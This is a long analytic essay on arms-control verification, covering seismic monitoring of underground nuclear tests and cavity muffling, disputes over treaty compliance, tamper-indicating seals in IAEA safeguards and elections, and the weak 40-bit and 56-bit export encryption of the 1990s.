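The conference recommended a system along Penney's lines. Accounts of its conclusions differed in emphasis. The CIA's summary included the condition that the 90 percent figure assumed enough control posts and ordinary seismic stations. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* said the experts thought supervising an agreement was technically possible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* instead stressed the unexplained events, which could lead one side to suspect the other of cheating between two and eight times a month. All of these points were in the experts' report, but someone who read only one account could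 have been reassured or alarmed, depending on which.

Edward Teller, a leading American weapon designer who opposed a ban, complained that the conference had not discussed deliberate evasion. He wrote that in a contest with the police, "the bootlegger has a great advantage". His complaint about the conference was fair, because the 90 percent figure applied to explosions that nobody was trying to hide.

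### How two explosions lowered confidence

In October 1958, shortly before treaty negotiations began, the United States carried out the Hardtack II tests. Only two of the eight underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, gave seismic data good enough to assess the Geneva system. American seismologists concluded from these data that the magnitude they had assigned to Rainier was too high. This meant that an explosion of a given yield would look like a smaller earthquake than they had thought, and smaller earthquakes are much more common.

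The data also cast doubt on the only method the Geneva experts had accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion should first push the ground upward at every distant station, while an earthquake should first pull it down at some of them. But noise often hid the direction of this first movement.

James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva network would reach its 90 percent target only at about 20 kilotons, not five, and that the number of earthquakes resembling an explosion of any given yield might be ten to fifteen times the earlier estimate.

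Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, soon gave Congress even more discouraging figures. He testified that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it was clear that the number in those two countries was about zero.

Several errors had compounded. Romney thought about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more happened each year, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He expected the Geneva network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but a sparser modern network can detect them down to 3 to 3.5. Estimates of how many earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union relied partly on records from 1932 and 1936. In 1962, researchers used better data and lowered the estimate for shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude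 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

These counts were wrong when Romney gave them. The pessimism about identification is easier to defend, because the direction of the first movement did turn out to be an unreliable way to tell earthquakes from explosions. Surface-wave methods later made that pessimism outdated, but researchers showed how well they worked only in 1963 and the years after, too late for the negotiators.

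The Soviet delegates weakened their case with a poor objection, first refusing to consider the new data because the seismometers were not the type the experts had specified. Later they also made a good one, arguing for leaving out stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from the explosions, where a layer deep in the Earth weakens P waves. Including those stations had lowered the average magnitudes and so raised the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions.

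### The theory of the big hole

In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, raised a more serious worry. He calculated that a large enough underground cavity could muffle an explosion, because the pressure on its walls would be too low to deform the rock permanently. The seismic signal might be as much as 300 times smaller, which would let a country hide all but its very largest tests.

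Bethe, who supported a ban, and Latter presented the theory to the Soviet delegation that autumn. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned". They asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to get around it. After several meetings they accepted that the theory was valid but said nobody had proved it would work in practice.

Further work confirmed that setting off an explosion in a cavity muffles its signal, but by less than first estimated. A panel of American scientists had already concluded in March 1959 that a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. In 1960 the United States set off chemical explosions in cavities in Project Cowboy and found that the signals were muffled by a factor of less than 300. Romney still told Congress in March 1963 that a cavity could weaken signals by a factor of 200.

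In 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton nuclear device in a salt dome in Mississippi, and in 1966 it fired a 0.38-kiloton device in the cavity that remained. The second explosion's signal was about 70 times weaker than the same yield would have produced without a cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment used this factor for low-frequency waves, but expected a cavity to weaken high-frequency waves, which newer seismometers could record, by only seven to ten times.

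Engineers also found it hard to prepare such an experiment. In 1962 an American project planned to spend one year and $3.2 million building a cavity for a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 it had exceeded that budget and had not begun construction. Richards and Zavales take this as a sign that muffling is difficult even for a government that does not need to keep it secret. One troubled project is weak evidence, but it suggests that cheating this way would not be routine.

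Latter was right about the physics, but his warning held only for small explosions, not for the large ones that had alarmed the negotiators. By 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment considered muffling implausible above 10 kilotons. Most experts believed that a good seismic network inside the Soviet Union, combined with strict treaty rules, could monitor compliance with a limit of about five kilotons. They disagreed about smaller explosions, and at one or two kilotons they had no proven way to identify every muffled test.

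### The treaty that left underground tests out

In February 1960 the United States proposed to get around the uncertainty by banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, provided that both sides also paused smaller tests. According to constants published decades later, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons at the main site the Soviet Union later developed. The Soviet negotiators had therefore unknowingly accepted a much stricter limit than the Americans thought they were offering.

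The two sides then argued over how many suspicious events foreigners could inspect on Soviet territory. The Americans at first asked for about 20 inspections a year, but by the winter of 1962–63 President Kennedy wanted eight to ten. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. American officials wanted inspections because they still expected many events that they could not explain from seismic data.

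New tests supported both sides of the argument. In May 1962, several new American stations detected a French underground explosion in Algeria. However, when the United States exploded a three-kiloton nuclear device about 350 metres underground in New Mexico in December 1961, American seismologists calculated a depth of about 130 kilometres and would have classified the test as an earthquake. They later learned to correct such errors using local measurements, but those were not available for much of the Soviet Union.

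The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It required no inspections, because each side assumed it could detect violations from outside the other's territory. Doubts about whether seismology could detect underground tests had helped to prevent a full ban, as had Soviet fear of espionage and opposition in the US Senate. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

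Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor explosions as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The American government paid for most of this progress because it took the earlier doubts seriously. It spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology before 1960, then funded a far larger programme that included about 125 standard seismic stations around the world. The false alarm therefore lasted roughly a decade, and government-funded researchers did much to expose it.

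### Did the Soviet Union break the 150-kiloton limit?

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate did not approve it for many years, but both governments said they would respect the limit. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

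The accusation depended largely on the constant in the yield formula. Richards and Zavales give published values for both countries' main sites:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Balapan, in Soviet Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a weapon of exactly 150 kilotons at Balapan. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.08. If an analyst puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula, the result is log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or 2.67. The lawful test then appears to have a yield of about 465 kilotons, roughly three times its actual yield.

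The difference arises because hot and possibly partly molten rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of P waves, while the older, colder rock under Kazakhstan transmits them well. Evernden and Marsh (1987) also attributed the difference to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. Surface waves mostly avoid the hot zone, so seismologists could check the explanation by comparing explosions with equal surface waves. P waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker than those from Kazakhstan.

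American officials avoided the extreme form of this error by subtracting a correction from Soviet magnitudes, and scientific panels repeatedly persuaded them to increase it. The government kept its exact constants secret, so outsiders could not fully check the accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment found that with a correction smaller than 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed 150 kilotons. The same method put about as many American tests above that yield.

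Random error explains such results. With an uncertainty factor of two, which officials often quoted for Soviet tests, a 150-kiloton explosion would measure between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 times out of 100. About half of all tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit would appear to exceed it. Using a correction of 0.35, the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest tests in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged 149.7 kilotons.

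The administration's supporters also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty, which might mean that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. But the same pattern had appeared there in the two years before the treaty, and Soviet officials may have moved large tests from another site. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, also found in a statistical study that the yields were consistent with the limit. This is strong evidence because the laboratory had little reason to favour stricter test bans.

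Richards and Sykes both sat on the Office of Technology Assessment's advisory panel, so these assessments are not fully independent of each other. However, the panel also included Livermore staff and a former CIA director.

### The joint experiment of 1988

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at its test site. The scientists lowered a cable into the ground near the device and calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. This measurement did not depend on the deep rock that had caused the dispute, so seismologists could use it to check their estimates. They later used P waves to estimate the yield of the Soviet explosion, on 14 September, at about 112 kilotons.

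Ringdal (1989) compared seismic estimates with yields that Soviet scientists had published. For four explosions, waves that travel mainly through the Earth's crust gave much more consistent results than P waves. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied 96 explosions at the main Soviet site and found a difference of about 0.15 magnitude units between its south-western and north-eastern parts. With the Balapan slope, that difference would change an estimated yield by more than half. Applying one correction to the whole site could therefore give an inaccurate yield for a single test.

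The two governments added detailed verification rules to the treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously on 25 September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine say the vote ended nearly a decade of debate. The evidence does not rule out small Soviet breaches of the 150-kiloton limit, but the seismic case for a "likely violation" had failed.

### The network today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a monitoring network that uses seismometers and instruments that detect underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In February, CTBTO (2026) reported that 307 of 337 planned facilities were certified. The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a tenth of the yield the Geneva experts had aimed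 to detect.

The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, twice examined whether monitoring could detect secret underground tests. In 2002 it judged that with the full network working, no country could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons, even by muffling it. In 2012 it found that a country testing secretly in Europe, Asia, North America or North Africa would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection under 10 percent, even with full muffling. The 2012 finding assumed well-calibrated stations and good knowledge of the background noise in each region.

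The monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than one kiloton. More than 20 seismic stations detected it, although the network was still incomplete, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada recorded radioactive xenon consistent with the test. North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to muffle them, so they are weak evidence of whether the network would detect a test that a country tried to hide. Analysts also have to deal with earthquakes triggered by the tests. *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026) reports nearly 1,400 of them since 2017.

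### Disputes about very small tests

Seismologists cannot verify a ban on explosions of every size, because any network will miss explosions below some size. After the United States alleged that Russia was conducting very small tests, a group of senior advisers to the CTBTO (2019) stressed that all signatories understood the treaty to mean "zero yield". In November 2025, President Trump said in a television interview that both Russia and China were testing in secret. He published no evidence, and both governments rejected the charge.

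In a speech on 17 February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave details of one alleged Chinese nuclear test. He described a magnitude 2.75 event on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, China's main test site, which a station in Kazakhstan had recorded from about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He also said that China had muffled the test in a large underground chamber, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

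China called the allegations "entirely without basis" and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume testing, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a summary of the dispute by the Japanese institute JIIA. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* notes that the American official who first made the charge, on 6 February, introduced it by referring to Trump's earlier announcement about testing. This is some reason for caution about the timing of the charge, but it isn't evidence about what happened in 2020.

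The public evidence is inconclusive. The CTBTO confirmed that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, whereas Yeaw had described a single explosion. It said both events were far below the size at which it could identify a nuclear explosion. The coordinates place them roughly 60 kilometres apart, though locations calculated from such weak signals may be inaccurate. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing in the images that would prove or disprove the charge. By comparison, the ten documented tests at Lop Nur from 1990 to 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026).

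A rough calculation shows why magnitude alone cannot settle the matter. With the Balapan constants, which may not suit Lop Nur or such a small event, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT exploded in direct contact with the rock. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the explosion could have been several hundred tonnes, or even more than a kiloton, depending on how the formula extends to small yields. The claim that the explosion was muffled makes the accusation harder to refute, because muffling would explain the weak signal. American intelligence agencies may have other evidence, but what they have published does not prove the accusation.

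On 30 September, the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to recognise low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated the kind of muffled test that China is alleged to have carried out.

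On-site inspections could provide better evidence, but the treaty allows them only after it enters into force. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported in September that 179 countries had ratified the treaty. It cannot enter into force until all 44 countries on a special list ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised on-site inspections in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

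## Tamper-indicating seals in nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors have to visit a store of plutonium to measure it, whereas seismologists can detect a nuclear test from another continent. The inspectors are away most of the time, so they rely on tamper-indicating seals to show whether anyone has touched the material since their last visit. A common kind is a loop of wire that runs through the fastening of a container, with its ends held inside a small metal cap. Opening the container should leave a sign on the wire or the cap.

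A seal can be thin and cheap because it only has to record that someone got in, whereas a lock has to keep people out. Unlike a burglar alarm, a seal reveals a break-in only when someone inspects it, as Johnston and Garcia point out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*.

IAEA inspectors seal casks of nuclear material, hatches, important plant equipment and the agency's own instruments. They seal the instruments because a camera's recordings are hard to trust if someone could have opened its housing unnoticed. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

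The technical safety claim is that if a seal is intact, nobody has touched the contents. The IAEA says almost the same, that after a successful check the inspector "knows that the material has not been touched". The agency's rules then allow less checking of other kinds. Nuclear Engineering International explains that seals and cameras, together called containment and surveillance, let inspectors measure the material itself less often. This saves a lot of work, since measurements made without taking samples are accurate only to within 1 to 10 percent and more accurate ones need a laboratory. But if someone defeats a seal, the measurement that would have revealed the loss may come much later.

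Iran shows how much inspectors can depend on seals. In June, after an interim peace accord with the United States, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any of it was missing. Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that the agency estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before the conflict.

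### The Los Alamos tests

From the early 1990s, the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos tried to defeat every seal it could study. A vulnerability assessment is an attempt to find and demonstrate ways around a security device, usually followed by advice on fixing the device. Government agencies and private companies paid for the work. The team included physicists, an artist, an industrial psychologist and a former car-body repairer (Johnston, 2005, *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*).

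The testers counted a seal as defeated only if they got past it and the usual inspection then found nothing wrong. Cutting the seal off did not count, because an inspector would notice.

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) reported on 79 seals that used no electrical power, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. The team defeated all 79, then defeated 15 more, including three electronic ones. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) describes 132 successful attacks on the 94 seals. The attacks took an average of 4.3 minutes, ranging from three seconds to just over two hours, and the tools and supplies for each cost an average of $56.

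The largest published set of results is in Johnston (2006), *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, which covers 244 seals in detail and about 200 more in less detail. Again the team defeated every one. For half of the 244, the fastest attack took 43 seconds or less, and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. The median time to think of the attack was 12 minutes, although learning to carry it out well often took much longer.

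These totals describe one growing collection of seals, so adding them together would count some seals more than once. The abstract of Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco's *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002) refers to 289 attacks on 198 "additional" seals, which suggests that the 198 were separate from the earlier 94. That would make 292 seals by 2002, more than the 244 the team reported four years later. Johnston and Garcia's statistics paper gives the same 289 attacks as the total for 198 designs, so 198 is almost certainly the running total.

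The drop in average attack time from 4.3 minutes to 1.4 minutes also does not show that seals got worse. The earlier figure averages all 132 attacks, including the slower ones on seals that the team defeated in several ways, while the later figure averages only the fastest attack on each seal.

A seal's price was a poor guide to how hard it was to defeat. The most expensive seals in the 2006 set cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but the correlation between price and defeat time was only 0.10, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. The team also found that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones.

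Johnston estimated that 60 percent of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, usually a change in how people installed or inspected the seal. Countermeasures for another 27 percent were feasible but harder or more expensive. Yet Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never adopted the simple changes. In Johnston and Garcia's experience, a worried security manager would ask whether there was an easy fix, relax on hearing that there was, and never put it in place.

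### How much the tests prove

The team's approach made a 100 percent failure rate likely. The testers believed that every security device has weaknesses and that an assessment which finds none is worthless. They had no fixed point at which to give up and pass a seal. The times and costs are therefore more informative than the share defeated. A seal that can be defeated in under a minute with $5 worth of equipment is much weaker than one that takes a year's work, though both would count as defeated.

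The times also assume a well-practised attacker. The testers could study a seal at leisure and rehearse on spare copies before being timed. They replied that a serious adversary could also get samples and practise, which is reasonable, but the 43-second figure excludes both the preparation and the difficulty of reaching a guarded seal.

The team tested only about one in seven of the 393 attacks in the 2006 set on people who used or inspected the seals, with rigorous blind tests for 7 percent and less formal tests for another 7 percent. It convinced users that the attack would fool an inspector with a demonstration in 22 percent of cases and with a briefing in 30 percent. For the remaining 34 percent, no user was available, and the testers relied on their own judgement. The attacks tested on inspectors probably faced harder conditions than they would in everyday use, since Johnston and Garcia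 write that managers tended to send their best inspectors, who knew that they were being tested.

Whether an attack on a seal succeeds also depends on how closely someone examines the seal. By 2002 the team had graded its attacks by the kind of examination they would survive, from a routine check to a laboratory analysis with the best forensic methods. It put about 15 percent in the top grade, meaning that it knew of no technique that would reveal them. The rest should in principle have been detectable with a close enough examination.

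In a 1997 Los Alamos National Laboratory press release, *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business*, the testers warned that a defeated seal does not necessarily mean the whole security programme has failed, because an intruder may also have to get past fences, guards and alarms. Johnston complained that people who learned of the results often went from trusting seals completely to thinking them useless. He argued that a seal could detect tampering well if its users understood the likely attacks and looked for them.

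The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that ordinary seals gave false reassurance under ordinary inspection. Some of the attacks were so simple that this was probably true from the day the seals went on sale. Many of the same seals would have revealed tampering under a better inspection procedure.

### When the suspect owns the building

Seals used in nuclear safeguards were among those that failed. *Cargo Security Issues 2006*, a set of slides on the team's work, says that about 19 percent of the 244 seals had a role in nuclear safeguards. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) says that at least 20 of the seals the team had defeated were then in nuclear use somewhere in the world. The team avoided naming products, so these figures do not give a failure rate for the IAEA's own seals.

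The same paper explains why seals face a harder test under a treaty than in a warehouse. A warehouse seal is fitted by the owner of the goods to guard against thieves with limited means, whereas under a treaty the suspect is the government that owns the building. That government has a nation's money and expertise, and the inspectors are outside for much of the time. Fences and guards also offer little reassurance, because the country under inspection controls them. The Los Alamos attacks needed only ordinary tools, so they may understate what a government could do.

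Some sites do not let inspectors touch containers or nuclear material, so inspectors have to watch the operator's staff handle the seals. Johnston and colleagues warn that few seals were designed for an installer who might be working against the inspector. The IAEA has limited this risk by letting operators apply a seal or remove it, but not both, according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*. At Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel, staff will have to seal and unseal casks about once a day for decades. Sending an inspector every time would be a heavy burden, so there is pressure to relax the rule if someone can design a seal that can be trusted even when operators both apply and remove it.

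A weak seal can still be useful to negotiators. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* argues that measures which mostly look like security are easier to agree on than rigorous ones, and can serve until the parties work out something better. Such measures also give inspectors a reason to enter a plant, where they may learn a lot by looking around and talking to staff. But the parties may never replace the temporary measure. The 20 percent line for uranium lost its accompanying limit on quantity in a similar way, and a weak seal could easily come to be thought strong after years of uneventful use.

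### How the IAEA checks its seals

The IAEA's traditional seal, in use since the 1960s, is a wire loop closed by a copper and brass cap. Its security depends largely on how it is examined after removal. Before sending it out, staff add an identification number and random scratches to the inside. When the seal is due for removal, the inspector checks the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna, where specialists check that it is the original and look for damage. This examination is much more thorough than a quick look on site, but it is slow and expensive, as White, Parada and colleagues (2024) note in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, and the result arrives after the inspector has left the site.

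Cameras provide a second check. The IAEA places them in storage areas, around spent fuel pools and along every route by which nuclear material could leave. They take pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more. Longer intervals suit places where moving anything requires a crane, because the job takes long enough to appear in the pictures. Someone who defeats a seal in 43 seconds may still need much longer to remove a heavy cask, and would also have to defeat the camera.

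The IAEA also requires a vulnerability assessment before it uses a new type of seal. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* explains that a bad result at that stage can waste years of development. A Moscow institute therefore suggested in 1998 that testers join the designers at the start, and the IAEA later obtained an improved adhesive seal developed this way. The Los Alamos team had likewise complained that commercial seals usually reached it after the design was finished and hard to change. Early involvement brings the testers closer to the makers, so it cannot fully replace a later attempt by outsiders to defeat the seal.

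In 2022 the IAEA demonstrated a replacement for the copper and brass seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate with unique patterns etched into its parts. Inspectors can check the new seal on site with a handheld reader and get the result immediately. The reader also records who attached the seal, where and when, which staff used to manage by hand. However, the reader and its software are now part of the safeguard and need protection too.

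In August 2025 the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* reported that the new seal was gradually replacing the old one. A new electronic seal was also in use at eight facilities in four countries. At five facilities, the agency had installed laser systems that detect anyone entering a storage area, so that inspectors do not have to seal each cask separately.

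The same report gives a reliability above 99.9 percent for the agency's cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems. That figure compares equipment failures with the number of times the systems were used. It is good evidence that the equipment keeps working, but it does not measure whether someone could fool it. A field record with no detected tampering would not settle this either, because successful tampering is, by definition, undetected.

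White and colleagues argue for changing seal designs regularly, because an adversary who finds a weakness can exploit it for as long as the design stays in service. By their count, the old metal seal had served for over 45 years. The successor they tried to develop at Sandia National Laboratories, a transparent seal filled with coloured beads that turn black when exposed to air, was too sensitive and gave false alarms. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour by mistake when it left the air-free chamber, and four more did so when the researchers inserted the wire. Worse, later tests showed that seals of this type could darken enough within three or four months at room temperature for an inspector to suspect tampering. Under a treaty, each false alarm could lead to an accusation against a government.

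The Los Alamos team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the moment of installation and erase it when someone opens the container. If the secret is missing, the inspector knows that someone has been inside. An ordinary seal has to preserve the sign of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to interfere with that sign. Tamper-resistant chips depend on a related idea. The team built nearly two dozen prototypes, one of them from less than $8 worth of parts, and said they were much more secure than conventional seals. Because the team designed these seals itself, its claim needs the same hostile testing that it gave other seals. Johnston expected that any seal could be defeated, even a better one.

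### Seals on American voting machines

American election officials have relied on seals with far less support. In 2004 the computer scientist Andrew Appel watched poll workers close a polling place in New Jersey, where plastic strap seals protected the cartridges that held the votes. Poll workers were supposed to write each seal's serial number on the official report. A colleague later obtained dozens of reports through a public-records request, and they showed that workers had forgotten to do so about half the time, Appel writes in *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*. Without the number, nobody could confirm afterwards that a cartridge still had its original seal.

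Even careful workers may not know what to look for. Princeton CITP's *Unpeeling the mystique of tamper-indicating seals* quotes a computer-security expert who served as an election judge and asked to handle the tamper-evident tape. With great concentration, he could tell peeled-off tape from untouched tape, but he did not see the other judges take that kind of care when they opened and closed the machines.

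Appel (2011), in *Why seals can't secure elections*, argued that a competent inspector is not enough in an election, because the losing side also has to believe the result. Officials would have to publish their procedures for using the seals, allow debate about how well they work, and train witnesses from the parties and the public to spot tampering. Appel doubted this was practical and knew of nowhere that had tried it.

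## Encryption weakened for export

In the 1990s the US government wanted the encryption that American companies sold abroad to be strong enough to stop thieves and business rivals but weak enough for American intelligence agencies to break. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Export-grade encryption had keys short enough for companies to get permission to sell it in other countries.

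### Key length and the cost of guessing

Cryptographers measure keys in bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number. If a cipher has no weakness to exploit, an attacker has to try one key after another, which is called a brute-force search. The table shows how long it takes to try every key at a billion guesses a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
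|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

An attacker trying every key finds the right one, on average, halfway through the search. Adding a second computer of the same speed halves the time, so anyone with enough money can buy a faster search.

These figures are for symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to scramble and unscramble a message. Public-key systems, which let strangers agree on a secret over an open network, can be broken by methods faster than trying every key, so they need much longer keys. A 512-bit public key is weak despite its length.

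A legal limit on key length would also allow less protection every year it stayed in force, because computers improve. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. Each doubling cancels one bit of key, so a cipher loses about 14 bits of protection in 20 years. The paper also pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key.

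### What the rules allowed

Until late 1996 the US government classed most encryption products as munitions, and the State Department decided who could export them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the main exception, a 1992 agreement with the software industry that allowed companies to export mass-market programs under looser rules if the programs used one of two named ciphers with 40-bit keys. The public keys used to protect those 40-bit keys could be up to 512 bits long. Companies could ask to export stronger encryption, but officials judged each request separately.

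The committee looked for the reasoning behind the 40-bit figure and found no "specific analytical basis." It thought the number was probably a political compromise. Thirteen of its members had security clearances, so secrecy probably doesn't explain why they found no basis. Even the 20 percent line for uranium started from an estimate of what a reactor needed and what a bomb could use.

No single document set out the technical claims behind the policy, but the policy made sense only if short keys protected ordinary users well enough, only governments could break them, and the weakness stayed abroad. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) quotes the journalist Steven Levy, who described export-grade products as "crypto lite", good against casual intruders but not against the government. Officials let banks use much stronger encryption for their transactions, which suggests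 they did not trust short keys where a lot of money was at stake.

### Who could break a 40-bit key

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French computer science institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. The message was an order to Netscape's online shop under a made-up name and address. Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers at three French institutions, and found the key in eight days after searching slightly more than half of the possible keys. He noted that many people had access to that much computing power. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one graphics computer that cost $83,000.

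Blaze and colleagues published their report the same month. They calculated that someone with a $400 plug-in card could find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at a cost of about eight cents per key if the card stayed busy for three years. With $10,000, the search would take 12 minutes. They concluded that 40-bit keys offered "virtually no protection" against brute force. They recommended at least 75 bits to protect data at the time, and 90 bits for new systems that had to last 20 years.

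The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted to export stronger products, paid for the meeting that led to the report, and several of the report's authors worked for technology companies. These ties matter little for the 40-bit result, because anyone could check it with arithmetic and a price list, and two people had already demonstrated it.

The claim that only governments could break such keys was probably false from the start. The 18-month rule implies that computing cost about four times as much in 1992 as in 1995, so the French search would have taken about a month in 1992 on equipment of the same price. A university or a large company could have done that. The public demonstration came three years after the agreement, and the 40-bit limit remained the general rule for some time afterward.

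Whether short keys protected ordinary users "well enough" is harder to judge, because in 1996 most people sent their messages unencrypted. The National Research Council thought that wide use of 40-bit ciphers would have significantly improved security in practice. It blamed the poor state of computer security mainly on careless users and badly built products. A thief scanning network traffic for credit card numbers would probably have skipped anything that took hours to decrypt, but someone seeking a particular company's plans would have been willing to wait.

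### Two years of 56-bit encryption

The committee wanted the government to let companies freely export products using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher the government had adopted in the 1970s. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. The National Research Council judged DES "good enough" for most purposes, and likely to remain so for the next decade, because only the most motivated and best-funded organisations could search for its keys. Blaze and colleagues had already called DES increasingly inadequate. They estimated that a company with $300,000 could find a DES key in 19 days with standard parts, or in three hours with custom chips.

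In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group in San Francisco, used a machine it had built for less than $250,000 to decrypt a DES message. According to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, the machine tried 92 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours, when it had covered about a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 an improved version took about 22 hours. The 1998 machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

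The committee's ten-year forecast had failed after two years. Many medium-sized companies could afford $250,000, which weakens the possible defence that the committee had expected highly motivated organisations, such as the foundation, to succeed. Blaze and colleagues erred in the other direction. They had predicted that a slightly more expensive machine would take three hours, but at 92 billion keys a second an average search takes about four and a half days. Their general warning was still much closer to the truth than the committee's forecast.

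Two months after the foundation's demonstration, the government allowed companies to export 56-bit products without a licence.

### Weak encryption at home

American law never limited the encryption people could use inside the United States, but many Americans ended up with the weaker export version. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in shops and offered a weaker one over the internet, where foreigners could also get it. Downloading was more convenient, so the weaker version became much more common in the United States too. Microsoft shipped a version of its Windows NT operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the National Research Council expected many not to bother.

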